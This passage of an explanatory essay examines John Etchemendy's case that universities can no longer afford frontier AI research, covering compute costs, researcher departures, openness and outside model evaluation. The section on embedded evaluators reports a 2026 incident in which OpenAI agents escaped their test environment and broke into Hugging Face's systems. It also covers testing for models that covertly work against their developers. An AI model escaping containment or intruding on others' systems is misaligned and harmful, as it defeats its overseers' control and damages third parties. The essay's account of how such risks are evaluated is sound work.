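# John Etchemendy on the compute gap between academic and industry AI research

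## Who is John Etchemendy, and what do they argue?

John Etchemendy is an American logician and philosopher who has taught at Stanford University since the 1980s. Since 2019, mostly in texts co-written with colleagues, Etchemendy has argued that universities can no longer afford advanced research in artificial intelligence and that the US government should help pay for it. Etchemendy wrote *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990), chaired Stanford's philosophy department, and was provost, the university's chief academic officer, from 2000 to 2017. No one has held that post longer, according to the profile *John Etchemendy* from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Etchemendy founded HAI in 2019 with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Christopher Manning, and became its co-director alongside Li. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution,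 a policy research centre at Stanford, Etchemendy recalled that Li, then a near neighbour, had suggested the institute, saying that AI was too dangerous to leave to computer scientists alone and that Stanford needed to bring philosophy, ethics and the social sciences into it.

Etchemendy no longer runs the institute. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science initiative under the HAI name and put Landay in sole charge. Etchemendy remains a senior fellow and advisor, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Li, who began the campaign for public computing with Etchemendy, moved to the advisory council and to a post advising Stanford's president.

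### Some terms

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer work through a very large body of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Compute* is the processing power needed to train a model or to run it afterward. People measure it in arithmetic operations, money, or chip-hours (a hundred chips running for ten hours make a thousand chip-hours). The chip is usually a *GPU*, or graphics processing unit, which was originally designed for drawing images and does many simple calculations at once. People often use the Nvidia H100 as a yardstick when comparing institutions' stocks of chips.

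The *compute gap* is the difference between the computing power available to university researchers and to AI companies. Klyman, Bao and colleagues, including Li but not Etchemendy, put it at more than a thousandfold in the 2024 HAI brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can run, study and modify it. Outsiders can usually send questions to a closed model and read its answers, but they cannot inspect its parameters. Scientists mean more by openness than open weights, since a company can release a model's parameters and still keep its training data, code and methods secret. The later texts with Etchemendy's name on them ask for all of these to be open.

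### The texts and who wrote them

Etchemendy shares the byline on everything they have published on the subject. Only their spoken remarks, in 2023 and 2024, are theirs alone.

- On 22 October 2019 Li and Etchemendy published an essay proposing a federal AI plan, Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019).
- On 28 March 2020 the same two called for a National Research Cloud, a federally backed service that would give academic researchers computing power and government data, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020).
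- On 31 October 2023 Etchemendy spoke at an HAI event about the CREATE AI Act, a bill to put the government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) on a legal footing. The institute's write-up, Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023), has only a few lines from Etchemendy. The remarks in it about GPU counts and departing colleagues are Li's.
- In December 2023 Li and Etchemendy wrote an op-ed for the *Wall Street Journal*. A technology news site reproduced long excerpts in Slashdot's *Why the US Needs a Moonshot Mentality for AI* (2023).
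- In April 2024 Peter Robinson interviewed Etchemendy and Li for the Hoover Institution. This is the fullest statement of the case in Etchemendy's own words.
- On 30 October 2025 Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning published Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025).
- On 26 December 2025 Etchemendy and seven Stanford colleagues answered a White House request for ideas on strengthening American science, in Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025).

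Etchemendy appears to have published nothing on the subject in 2026. Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, credited Li and Etchemendy jointly with the idea of a national cloud in Stanford HAI's *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023), and dated the idea to the institute's launch in 2019.

### The argument

Etchemendy does not number the steps anywhere, but the case comes apart into three claims:

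1. Advanced AI research needs computing, data and staff that universities cannot afford, so researchers leave.
2. Company research serves products and is increasingly closed, so some work is left undone and some systems go unexamined.
3. Government has paid before when a science outgrew university budgets, and it should do so again.

Etchemendy has been most blunt about cost, telling the Hoover Institution that scientists at universities "can no longer play in the game" because computing costs too much and the data is out of reach. Data is a separate problem, since a laboratory with plenty of chips still cannot study hospital treatment without access to the records. In 2020 Etchemendy and Li wrote that industry and government between them control most of the large datasets, which is why they asked for government data as well as machines. The argument about staff developed more slowly. The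 2020 call included a request for "the necessary expertise" to use the cloud, and by 2025 Etchemendy and their three co-authors were saying outright that universities lack the right mix of researchers and software engineers.

Etchemendy described the loss of researchers fairly cautiously. At the 2023 event they said that the shortage of computing and data "risks a brain drain from the academy". Stanford HAI reported that Li went further, saying that researchers were already having to leave and that companies were drawing them with pay and perks as well as better equipment. This difference matters for the remedy because a public computing service gives researchers who left for better equipment a reason to return, but does much less for those who left for higher pay.

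Etchemendy told Robinson that the developments coming out of industry were "great", and that companies are better than universities at work that can become a product within one to three years. But university scientists do not have to ask when a result will sell, so if only companies can afford the research, nobody will do the work that has no product in view. These points are Etchemendy's own. The worry about unexamined systems comes from the joint op-ed, where Li and Etchemendy wrote that public-sector researchers need to replicate AI models and examine how they work. The complaint that companies are becoming less open comes from the four-author essay of 2025.

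To support the claim about government, Etchemendy cited two precedents in the Hoover interview. One was the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research. Etchemendy credited its creation to Vannevar Bush, who persuaded President Truman, and called it one of the greatest policy decisions the country has made. The other was high-energy physics. A physicist could once keep a particle accelerator, a Van de Graaff generator, in the office. As experiments came to need higher energies, the machines became too expensive for any university, and the federal government paid for the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) and later for Fermilab near Chicago. Etchemendy also described CERN, the European laboratory, as a latecomer when it is older than both, but this error doesn't affect the argument. A more serious problem with the comparison is that no industry was building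 bigger accelerators for profit, so physicists never had to compete with companies for the machines or for the people to run them.

Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm had written that the Biden administration's AI policy was about special-interest "rent seeking", meaning the pursuit of income through government favour. Robinson asked Etchemendy why a request for taxpayers' money from professors at a university with an endowment of tens of billions of dollars was any different. Etchemendy pointed to the National Science Foundation and added that nobody was asking for higher faculty salaries. This is a decent reply to the charge that public research money is wasted, but it doesn't address the endowment. He could have given a better answer from the 2020 Stanford HAI text in which he and Li proposed the cloud for all the country's colleges and universities, most of which are far less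 wealthy than Stanford.

### How the emphasis moved

In 2019, Li and Etchemendy asked for at least $120 billion over ten years, but computing was a small part of the request, and they mentioned the National Research Cloud in only part of one sentence. Research was to get $7 billion a year, and the rest was for education and entrepreneurs. They described American unreadiness for AI as "a national emergency in the making" and relied on economic forecasts, including an estimate from the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. They were already suspicious of commercial motives, and complained that the advantage in data and computing lay with giant corporations whose incentives favour "click-through" rates over benefits to society.

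Five months later, Etchemendy and Li proposed only the cloud. They now named two threats to American research, the lack of compute and the scarcity of useful data, and illustrated the scale of the problem with the nearly $1.5 million Google had spent on computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. They still framed the problem as a national one, warning that the shortage threatened America's position in the world. By then HAI had organised the presidents and provosts of 22 universities behind a joint letter to the President and Congress, but it held the letter back when the pandemic arrived.

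By the end of 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT, Li and Etchemendy had a new argument for academic AI research. In op-ed excerpts carried by Slashdot, they wrote that AI models show "sometimes unpredictable" capabilities and behaviours, and that researchers outside the companies are needed to understand them. In another line, which Robinson read out, they said they wanted academic institutions to take a leading role in assessing and benchmarking the technology. Li told Robinson that the op-ed was about funding public-sector and academic research, and Etchemendy said they favoured "very light-handed and informed regulation" and opposed the heavy-handed, top-down kind.

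The essay of October 2025 is the most self-critical of the texts. Much of it concerns open science. Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning listed the signs that companies were retreating from it: Meta had announced drastic cuts to its research unit, Google's DeepMind had put six-month embargoes on papers, and OpenAI was favouring blog posts over peer-reviewed publication. But when they came to the reports that Meta had offered top researchers signing packages of around $100 million or more, they laid the blame closer to home. Such prices, they wrote, pointed to a "market failure of universities", which were not training enough people who knew how to build large models. (One such package would have paid for Meena's computing more than sixty times over, which gives some idea of how far the sums had moved since 2020.)

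Two months later, the eight signatories of the response to the White House turned this into a request. They conceded that "the traditional academic research model must be modified for the AI era" and asked for what they called team science, in which scientists from a given field, computer scientists and software engineers work together using shared computing and data. They named SLAC as an inspiration, making the physics comparison that Etchemendy had made aloud in 2024 part of a joint proposal. They now described NAIRR, the nearest thing to the cloud they had asked for, as "an essential first step" (full text in Stanford HAI, 2025).

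The needs described in 2025 are harder to meet than those described in 2020. In 2020, Etchemendy and Li expected the cloud to release a "pent-up supply" of research, as if universities lacked only the machines. If the 2025 diagnosis is right, few universities could train a large model even if a government gave them all the chips they had asked for, because most lack the engineers or the habit of working in large teams.

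It is difficult to tell how far Etchemendy himself changed his mind, because the self-criticism appears only in texts with several authors, and the audience probably accounts for some of the variation. The earlier theme of national leadership returned in December 2025 in a document addressed to the White House, where the signatories warned that the United States could lose its chance to lead the next groundbreaking technology. Etchemendy's colleagues have since applied the later version of the argument to running the institute. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), an interview about the merger, Landay described replacing the traditional five-person laboratory with teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and data scientists. Landay also thanked Etchemendy as one of those who had laid the foundation for the new institute.

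## Can universities still do frontier AI research?

In 2024, Etchemendy told the Hoover Institution that university scientists "can no longer play in the game". This could mean that universities cannot train a frontier model, or that their researchers cannot study such models or use them in other sciences. The claim about training is the easiest to check, and it is the one Etchemendy and Li had in mind in 2020, when they cited the $1.5 million cost of Google's Meena chatbot. It is true, and by a wider margin than in 2020. The claims that university researchers cannot study frontier models or use them in other sciences are much more doubtful.

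### Compute

Meena now looks cheap beside Google's Gemini Ultra, a frontier model of 2023. In the HAI brief of December 2024, Klyman and colleagues put the cost of Gemini Ultra's computing at almost $200 million. They also reported that, among the better-equipped universities, Harvard had bought 384 H100 chips, the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600, and Princeton planned to buy 300. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Academics who had any such chips typically had between one and eight.

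In 2023, Stanford HAI reported that Li knew of no university with more than 1,000 GPUs. But at least one, the University of Florida, had launched a cluster in 2021 with 1,120 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. A rough calculation shows that this correction makes little difference to the argument.

Stanford's cluster, Marlowe, reportedly has 248 H100s. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. All 248 chips together would therefore perform about 10^17 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^25 operations, roughly half the usual estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, would take them about 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, even if nobody else at Stanford used the cluster.

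| Cluster | H100s | Time for a run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Marlowe) | 248 | 3.2 years |
| Princeton | 300 | 2.6 years |
| Harvard | 384 | 2.1 years |
| UT Austin | 600 | 1.3 years |
| xAI, 2024 | 100,000 | 2.9 days |

But companies train for much longer than three days. Leading developers have trained models for more than 100 days at a time, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical report on the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A hundred days on xAI's 2024 cluster is ten million chip-days, which would take Marlowe about 110 years. Buying a cluster of that size is also unrealistic for a university. Texas A&M is spending $45 million on 760 chips of the H100's generation, and at that price 100,000 would cost about $6 billion.

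Notable AI models now rarely come from universities. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of such models, chosen by hand because they advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were highly cited. Universities produced the most models on that list each year until 2014. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues counted 15 notable models from universities and 51 from industry. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted one from a university, 87 from companies and five from collaborations between the two. The list is incomplete and probably favours large models, but those limits are unlikely to fully explain a fall from 15 to one in two years.

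*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities between 2020 and 2025, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. The survey covers the computing clusters of more than 50 leading American institutions, along with those of national laboratories and companies. It counts only permanent installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion operations a second, and excludes cloud credits. At the estimated rates, the ratio of company to university computing grows by about half each year (1.78 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.51) and doubles in about 20 months.

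These rates are shaky. Shu and colleagues do not show how they calculated them. Their industry examples use the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, while their laboratory figures use the 64-bit arithmetic of the standard supercomputer benchmark. The same chip scores far lower in 64-bit arithmetic. The laboratory figures are also inconsistent. Shu and colleagues describe performance as doubling every 18 months, which is growth of 59% a year, not the 43% they give. The two machines they cite reached 0.20 exaflops in 2020 and 1.74 in 2024 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), which implies growth of 72% a year.

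The industry rate is probably too low. According to Stanford HAI's index, the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With universities growing at 18% a year, the gap would double in about eight months. But this comparison is also flawed, because many of those chips are used to answer customers' questions rather than for research.

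The gap had already changed what academics worked on. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become less common in the topics that need the most computing, especially large general-purpose models. Academics were turning instead to models that companies had trained and released.

### Data

In their 2020 Stanford HAI text, Etchemendy and Li gave examples of the data they wanted, most of which belonged to the federal government. The federal data included health records from Medicare, the Veterans Administration and TRICARE, which insures military families, all with privacy protection, and weather data for forecasting storms and crop yields. Universities can buy chips, but they can use this data only if the agency concerned agrees to share it.

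Company data is harder still, because outsiders often don't know what data companies have. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes of several of their largest models, according to the 2026 index. Academics who want to study how much those models' abilities depend on their data therefore don't know how much data was used.

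At the 2023 event, Li gave a different kind of example, in which researchers had data that no company had but not enough storage for it. Li's team had put privacy-protecting cameras in intensive care units at a Stanford hospital and had, Li said, the first continuous video of its type. When the team ran short of storage, it had to delete some of the video, and it chose stretches when the patient was out of the room. A shared computing service could have provided the storage without any change in the rules on access.

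### Who leaves, and what follows

When Etchemendy spoke in 2023 of a "risk" of brain drain, researchers had already been moving to companies for two decades. The best measurements come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched publication records to US payroll records and so could follow 42,000 AI researchers even after they stopped publishing. The share of them working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves out of universities sped up around 2017, mainly because more young researchers left for large, long-established firms.

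Researchers who left for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year. They also took out over six times as many patents, but from a low base, and their chance of patenting at all rose by only six percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as a shift from open science to proprietary work. That seems right, although a researcher who publishes less may be doing just as much research.

Their study has limits. They count as industry any employer that is not a college or university, which would include hospitals and non-profit laboratories. They could match only 63% of the paper-and-author pairs to payroll records. Their data ends between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT and before the pay offers that have since made the news.

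Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. Schneier and Sanders, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), highlighted an estimate from a model built on nearly seven million papers. It found that researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. This compares two extremes, and the chance of moving could still be small even for the first group.

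Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, using data on 150,000 computer scientists. They compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Because the two groups were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that companies hire people because of their academic success. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result, plus 2,000 in the rest of computer science.

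In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students from those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely reason was that the students had learned less about AI. Because they measured start-ups rather than research, their findings are only indirect evidence of whether research at those universities got worse.

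All this evidence describes the period up to about 2021. More recent figures from Etchemendy's own institute, Stanford HAI, show a shift towards academia. Its *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Among new AI PhDs whose first job the survey recorded, the number going to industry barely changed, from 280 in 2022 to 288 in 2024, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%, and the index's editors concluded that this challenges the idea of a brain drain.

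That goes a little far. The figures cover only a few hundred people, and they leave out established professors, whose departures do the most damage. But the trend fits poorly with Etchemendy's argument, because the compute gap was widening very quickly in those two years. If a lack of computing were the main reason young researchers leave, more of them should have been leaving.

### Pay or machines?

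Klyman and colleagues, like Li, attributed the drain to both pay and computing, while Etchemendy cited only the shortage of computing and data. The earnings figures give some idea of how much of the drain is due to pay.

For the best-paid scientists, money alone might explain the move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the equivalent academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. A shared computing cluster can't make up for a difference of $1.5 million a year, and closing that gap for a hundred people would cost $150 million a year.

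Most researchers face a much smaller pay gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men in the same data averaged about $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women about $113,000 and $77,000. These differences are large, but other benefits could outweigh them. Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that companies that let their scientists publish can hire them for roughly 20% less than companies that don't. If some scientists will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, others might accept it for access to a good computing cluster, provided a university had one to offer.

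None of these studies directly measured whether more computing keeps researchers at universities. The ideal evidence would be a university that suddenly acquired a lot of computing and then kept more of its staff than its neighbours did. Until someone finds such a case, the fair reading is that shared computing might keep some mid-level researchers but would do little to keep the stars. Some researchers who leave also return. Li, one of the famous departures that Akcigit and colleagues open with, took leave from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's AI work and then came back.

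### What a university budget still buys

Etchemendy's remark was arguably too gloomy. Companies hired away most of the researchers between 2000 and 2019, but by Akcigit and colleagues' count, the companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Most published AI research still came from outside industry.

Academics can also train their own models, provided the models are small. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what hardware they had, then measured how long it would take to reproduce known models on it. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with carefully chosen training settings, four GPUs could do it in 18 days, using well under half the total GPU time.

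Larger efforts outside the big companies have gone further. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI's index reports that it performs about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an open language model that was never meant to compete with frontier models. Neither project is within reach of an ordinary computer science department, but both show that a well-organised public or non-profit team can produce a serious model without a company's budget.

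Many researchers don't need to train a model, because they can download one that someone else has paid for. By Stanford HAI's count, unrestricted open weights were the second most common way to release a notable model in 2025. The most common was access through an API, which lets outside software query a model without downloading it. For many academic purposes, the model doesn't have to be the best in existence.

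A model of a given ability also gets cheaper to train and run as chips and methods improve, so an experiment that was too expensive for a graduate student one year may be affordable a few years later.

Etchemendy's side has replies to all of these points, though some are stronger than others. The price of a given level of ability falls, but companies respond by spending more to reach a higher one, so a university that waits for lower prices will always be some way behind. Waiting may be fine for research on how people use chatbots, but it does not work for research on what the newest systems can do.

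Open weights also leave out a lot. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's index, developers released 80 without the training code and made the code fully open source for only four. Someone with the weights can examine a model's internals, but to find out why it turned out as it did, they would often have to train it again with something changed, which is expensive, at least for large models.

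Stanford HAI classifies some notable models as unreleased, meaning that only their developers and selected partners have access to them. A university team cannot study these models without the developer's permission, however much computing power or funding it has.

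## Why should AI research be independent of companies?

The second step of Etchemendy's argument is that society needs AI research outside companies. He and various co-authors have given four reasons: companies neglect work with no product in view, outsiders need to check what AI models do, companies share less than they used to, and somebody has to train the next generation. A developer's power to keep a model to itself complicates this argument, because the proposed remedy is largely computing power, which does not give outsiders access to the model.

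### Research with no product in view

Etchemendy told the Hoover Institution that companies are better at development and universities at curiosity-driven research. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, had made the same argument almost 80 years earlier in a 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush called basic research the "scientific capital" that new products draw on. He argued that commercial pressure keeps companies from adding much to it, so the government should pay universities to do so. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. Economists later added that companies are also reluctant to fund basic research because their rivals learn from the discoveries too, so the company that paid can't keep all the benefit.

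Etchemendy credited this policy with putting the United States ahead in every technology field, which he told Robinson was "not an accident". The country doesn't lead in every field (China makes most of the world's batteries and solar panels), and military contracts, immigration and venture capital all helped in the fields where it does. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that public research produces useful things companies would not have paid for. That is hard to dispute. The internet, for example, grew out of networks funded by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation.

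AI fits the pattern less well, because AI companies have done a lot of basic research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In their 2025 essay for Stanford HAI, Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning listed the open work that built modern AI, including Google's software library TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, as well as Geoffrey Hinton's university research on speech and image recognition.

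Companies had good reason to be generous at the time, since they didn't yet know which research would make money and they wanted to hire academics who liked to publish. Now that a good idea can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, Bush's argument probably applies to AI better than it did in 2017. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel after they moved to industry, which also supports his argument.

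### What it takes to check a model

Etchemendy explained almost in passing why AI models need studying, when Robinson asked what was new about them. IBM's programmers wrote Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, to search through possible moves and weigh them up. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a neural network that learned its strategy from examples and play instead of having it written by programmers. Etchemendy pointed out that the patterns it learned are not always the ones people see. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to the experts watching, and AlphaGo went on to win.

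If a system's builders can't predict what it will do, somebody has to test it to find out. Etchemendy gave an old example of what can go wrong, in which an American warship equipped with the automated Aegis defence system shot down an Iranian passenger plane. He also denied that an AI system could improve itself until it became a superintelligence, so his case for scrutiny does not rest on that risk.

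In their 2023 op-ed, Li and Etchemendy therefore called for outsiders to examine the models and for universities to lead in assessing them. They also wrote that big technology companies "can't be left to govern themselves", and in the excerpts on Slashdot they wanted government laboratories to take a larger role.

This kind of scrutiny requires computing, access and the freedom to publish, and more chips provide only the computing. Researchers can query a released model fairly cheaply, but to replicate one they need its training data and code as well as a lot of chips. They need the company's permission to learn how it tests its models or what the models do inside the company before release, and the company may insist on reading the results first.

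Academics have done well at less expensive research. According to Stanford HAI's annual report, its Center for Research on Foundation Models evaluated 78 language models on five sets of safety tests in the 2024–25 academic year. It also evaluated 48 models that handle images, using 35 datasets, and 17 that handle audio, using 20.

Researchers at the same centre also help to produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing and the use of their models. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies rather than growing secrecy. Work like this doesn't need a large cluster, and the researchers can compare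 rival companies without asking any of them for permission to publish.

### The evaluators inside the companies

Tests on released models miss a lot, as a 2026 incident showed. A group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang said hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period, speaking at a panel described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*

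Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

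In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR, a non-profit that assesses the most capable models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

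| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, including how far AI is speeding up AI research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
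| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

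OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

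METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outside evaluators can learn when they have access, and that access doesn't give them freedom to publish. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider who could only query a released model could hardly have reached either conclusion.

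However, readers must take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered to its conclusions.

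Even this was an improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

None of these evaluators is a university. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI which outside organisations had tested its models before release, OpenAI did not name a university either. It listed the American and British government safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and another private laboratory, Pattern Labs. Even at the HAI panel, the political scientist Rob Reich relied on reports by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to explain what worried him most about the Hugging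 Face incident.

The work requires people who can work in a company's offices for weeks or months, pass its screening and accept its redactions, which would be difficult for a professor with classes to teach or a doctoral student who has to publish a thesis. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why universities are absent, since OpenAI is paying for the computing Transluce uses.

Li and Etchemendy were right that outsiders need to examine the models, and by 2026 two of the leading companies had conceded this. Government institutes also do some of the work that Li and Etchemendy wanted government laboratories to do. But their claim that universities should lead the assessments looks wrong for unreleased models, at least for now.

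Universities have one clear advantage in that tenured professors don't need a company's goodwill. METR's critics think METR does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI company employees (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges wrote this before METR's November reports, which were somewhat uncomfortable for Anthropic, but the point about revocable authority still holds.

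Academics might therefore do more good by checking the evaluators' work than by competing with them for places at OpenAI. They could develop test methods and repeat published tests on released models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### Openness

The 2025 essay is broadly right that companies are becoming less open about their research, but its two main examples need qualifying. Meta did cut its research unit, FAIR, in October 2025, but the total of about 600 job losses reported by Axios also covered Meta's AI product and infrastructure teams, so it doesn't show how many researchers FAIR lost. The Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported in April 2025 that DeepMind's six-month embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. DeepMind was still publishing other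 work.

Etchemendy and his co-authors attributed the secrecy to commercial pressure. Anthropic gives a second reason, that some of the information could help malicious actors. The essay doesn't address this reason, which is a serious omission because nobody should want a company to publish instructions for defeating its own safeguards. But the reason is also convenient for a company, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a secret protects the public or the business.

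Landay, speaking without Etchemendy in a 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, said that nobody can judge whether AI systems are safe "if you don't know what's in them". Embedded evaluators solve part of that problem, because at least a few outsiders now know what the systems contain. But open publication lets thousands of strangers find mistakes and build on the work, and embedded evaluators can't replace that.

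Universities depend on companies' openness more than the essay suggests. Stanford Alpaca, a small 2023 chatbot that the essay cites as an example of open academic work, started from a model whose weights Meta had released to researchers and was trained on answers from an OpenAI model. If companies stopped releasing weights, a lot of low-cost academic research would become impossible. This dependence is a better argument for public computing than the one about scrutiny, because public institutions with enough chips, data and engineers could train their own open models.

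### Training the next generation

The same essay's complaint that universities train too few model builders is based on the view that students learn to build models by working in large teams with software engineers.

Companies train some people themselves, but probably fewer than the industry as a whole needs, because a company may lose the people it trains to a rival. It is less obvious that taxpayers should make up the difference, since most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, and a company that can reportedly offer $100 million for one researcher could afford to sponsor many students.

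The need for evaluators strengthens the argument. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and independence, which means holding no equity in the company they are evaluating. Someone who trained at a university is more likely to have both than someone who trained at an AI company, who will often have the expertise but may own shares in the company.

### Trust and rent-seeking

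Robinson put two objections to Etchemendy and Li in 2024. Robinson first asked why the public should rely on universities to assess AI when, in a recent Gallup poll, only 36% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, down from 57% eight years earlier.

Neither Li nor Etchemendy answered. Li talked instead about what public research could produce, such as cancer cures and maps of biodiversity. Etchemendy had barely begun to speak when Robinson moved on to the next objection.

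Public confidence had recovered a little by 2025, when Gallup put it at 42%. But the poll measures feelings about higher education in general, including campus politics, so it is weak evidence of whether people would believe a university's safety tests over a company's own. The best answer would have been that readers shouldn't have to trust universities. If academics publish their data and methods, others, including people who dislike universities, can repeat the tests. This only works where researchers are free to publish.

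Robinson's second objection was the charge of rent-seeking. Etchemendy responded by pointing to the National Science Foundation and denying any wish for higher salaries. But researchers can gain from a grant without a rise in salary, and rent-seeking depends partly on who controls the money. The foundation's history offers a better answer, which Etchemendy left out of his brief account. Truman vetoed the first bill to create the foundation, in 1947, because it would have put public money under the control of scientists who were not properly answerable to the president. The version he signed in 1950 let the president appoint the director. A public computing service could address the charge in a similar way if its officials answered to the government and researchers competed openly for time on the machines. Otherwise, the institutions that lobbied for it, including Stanford, might get most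 of the benefit.

### Company money in universities

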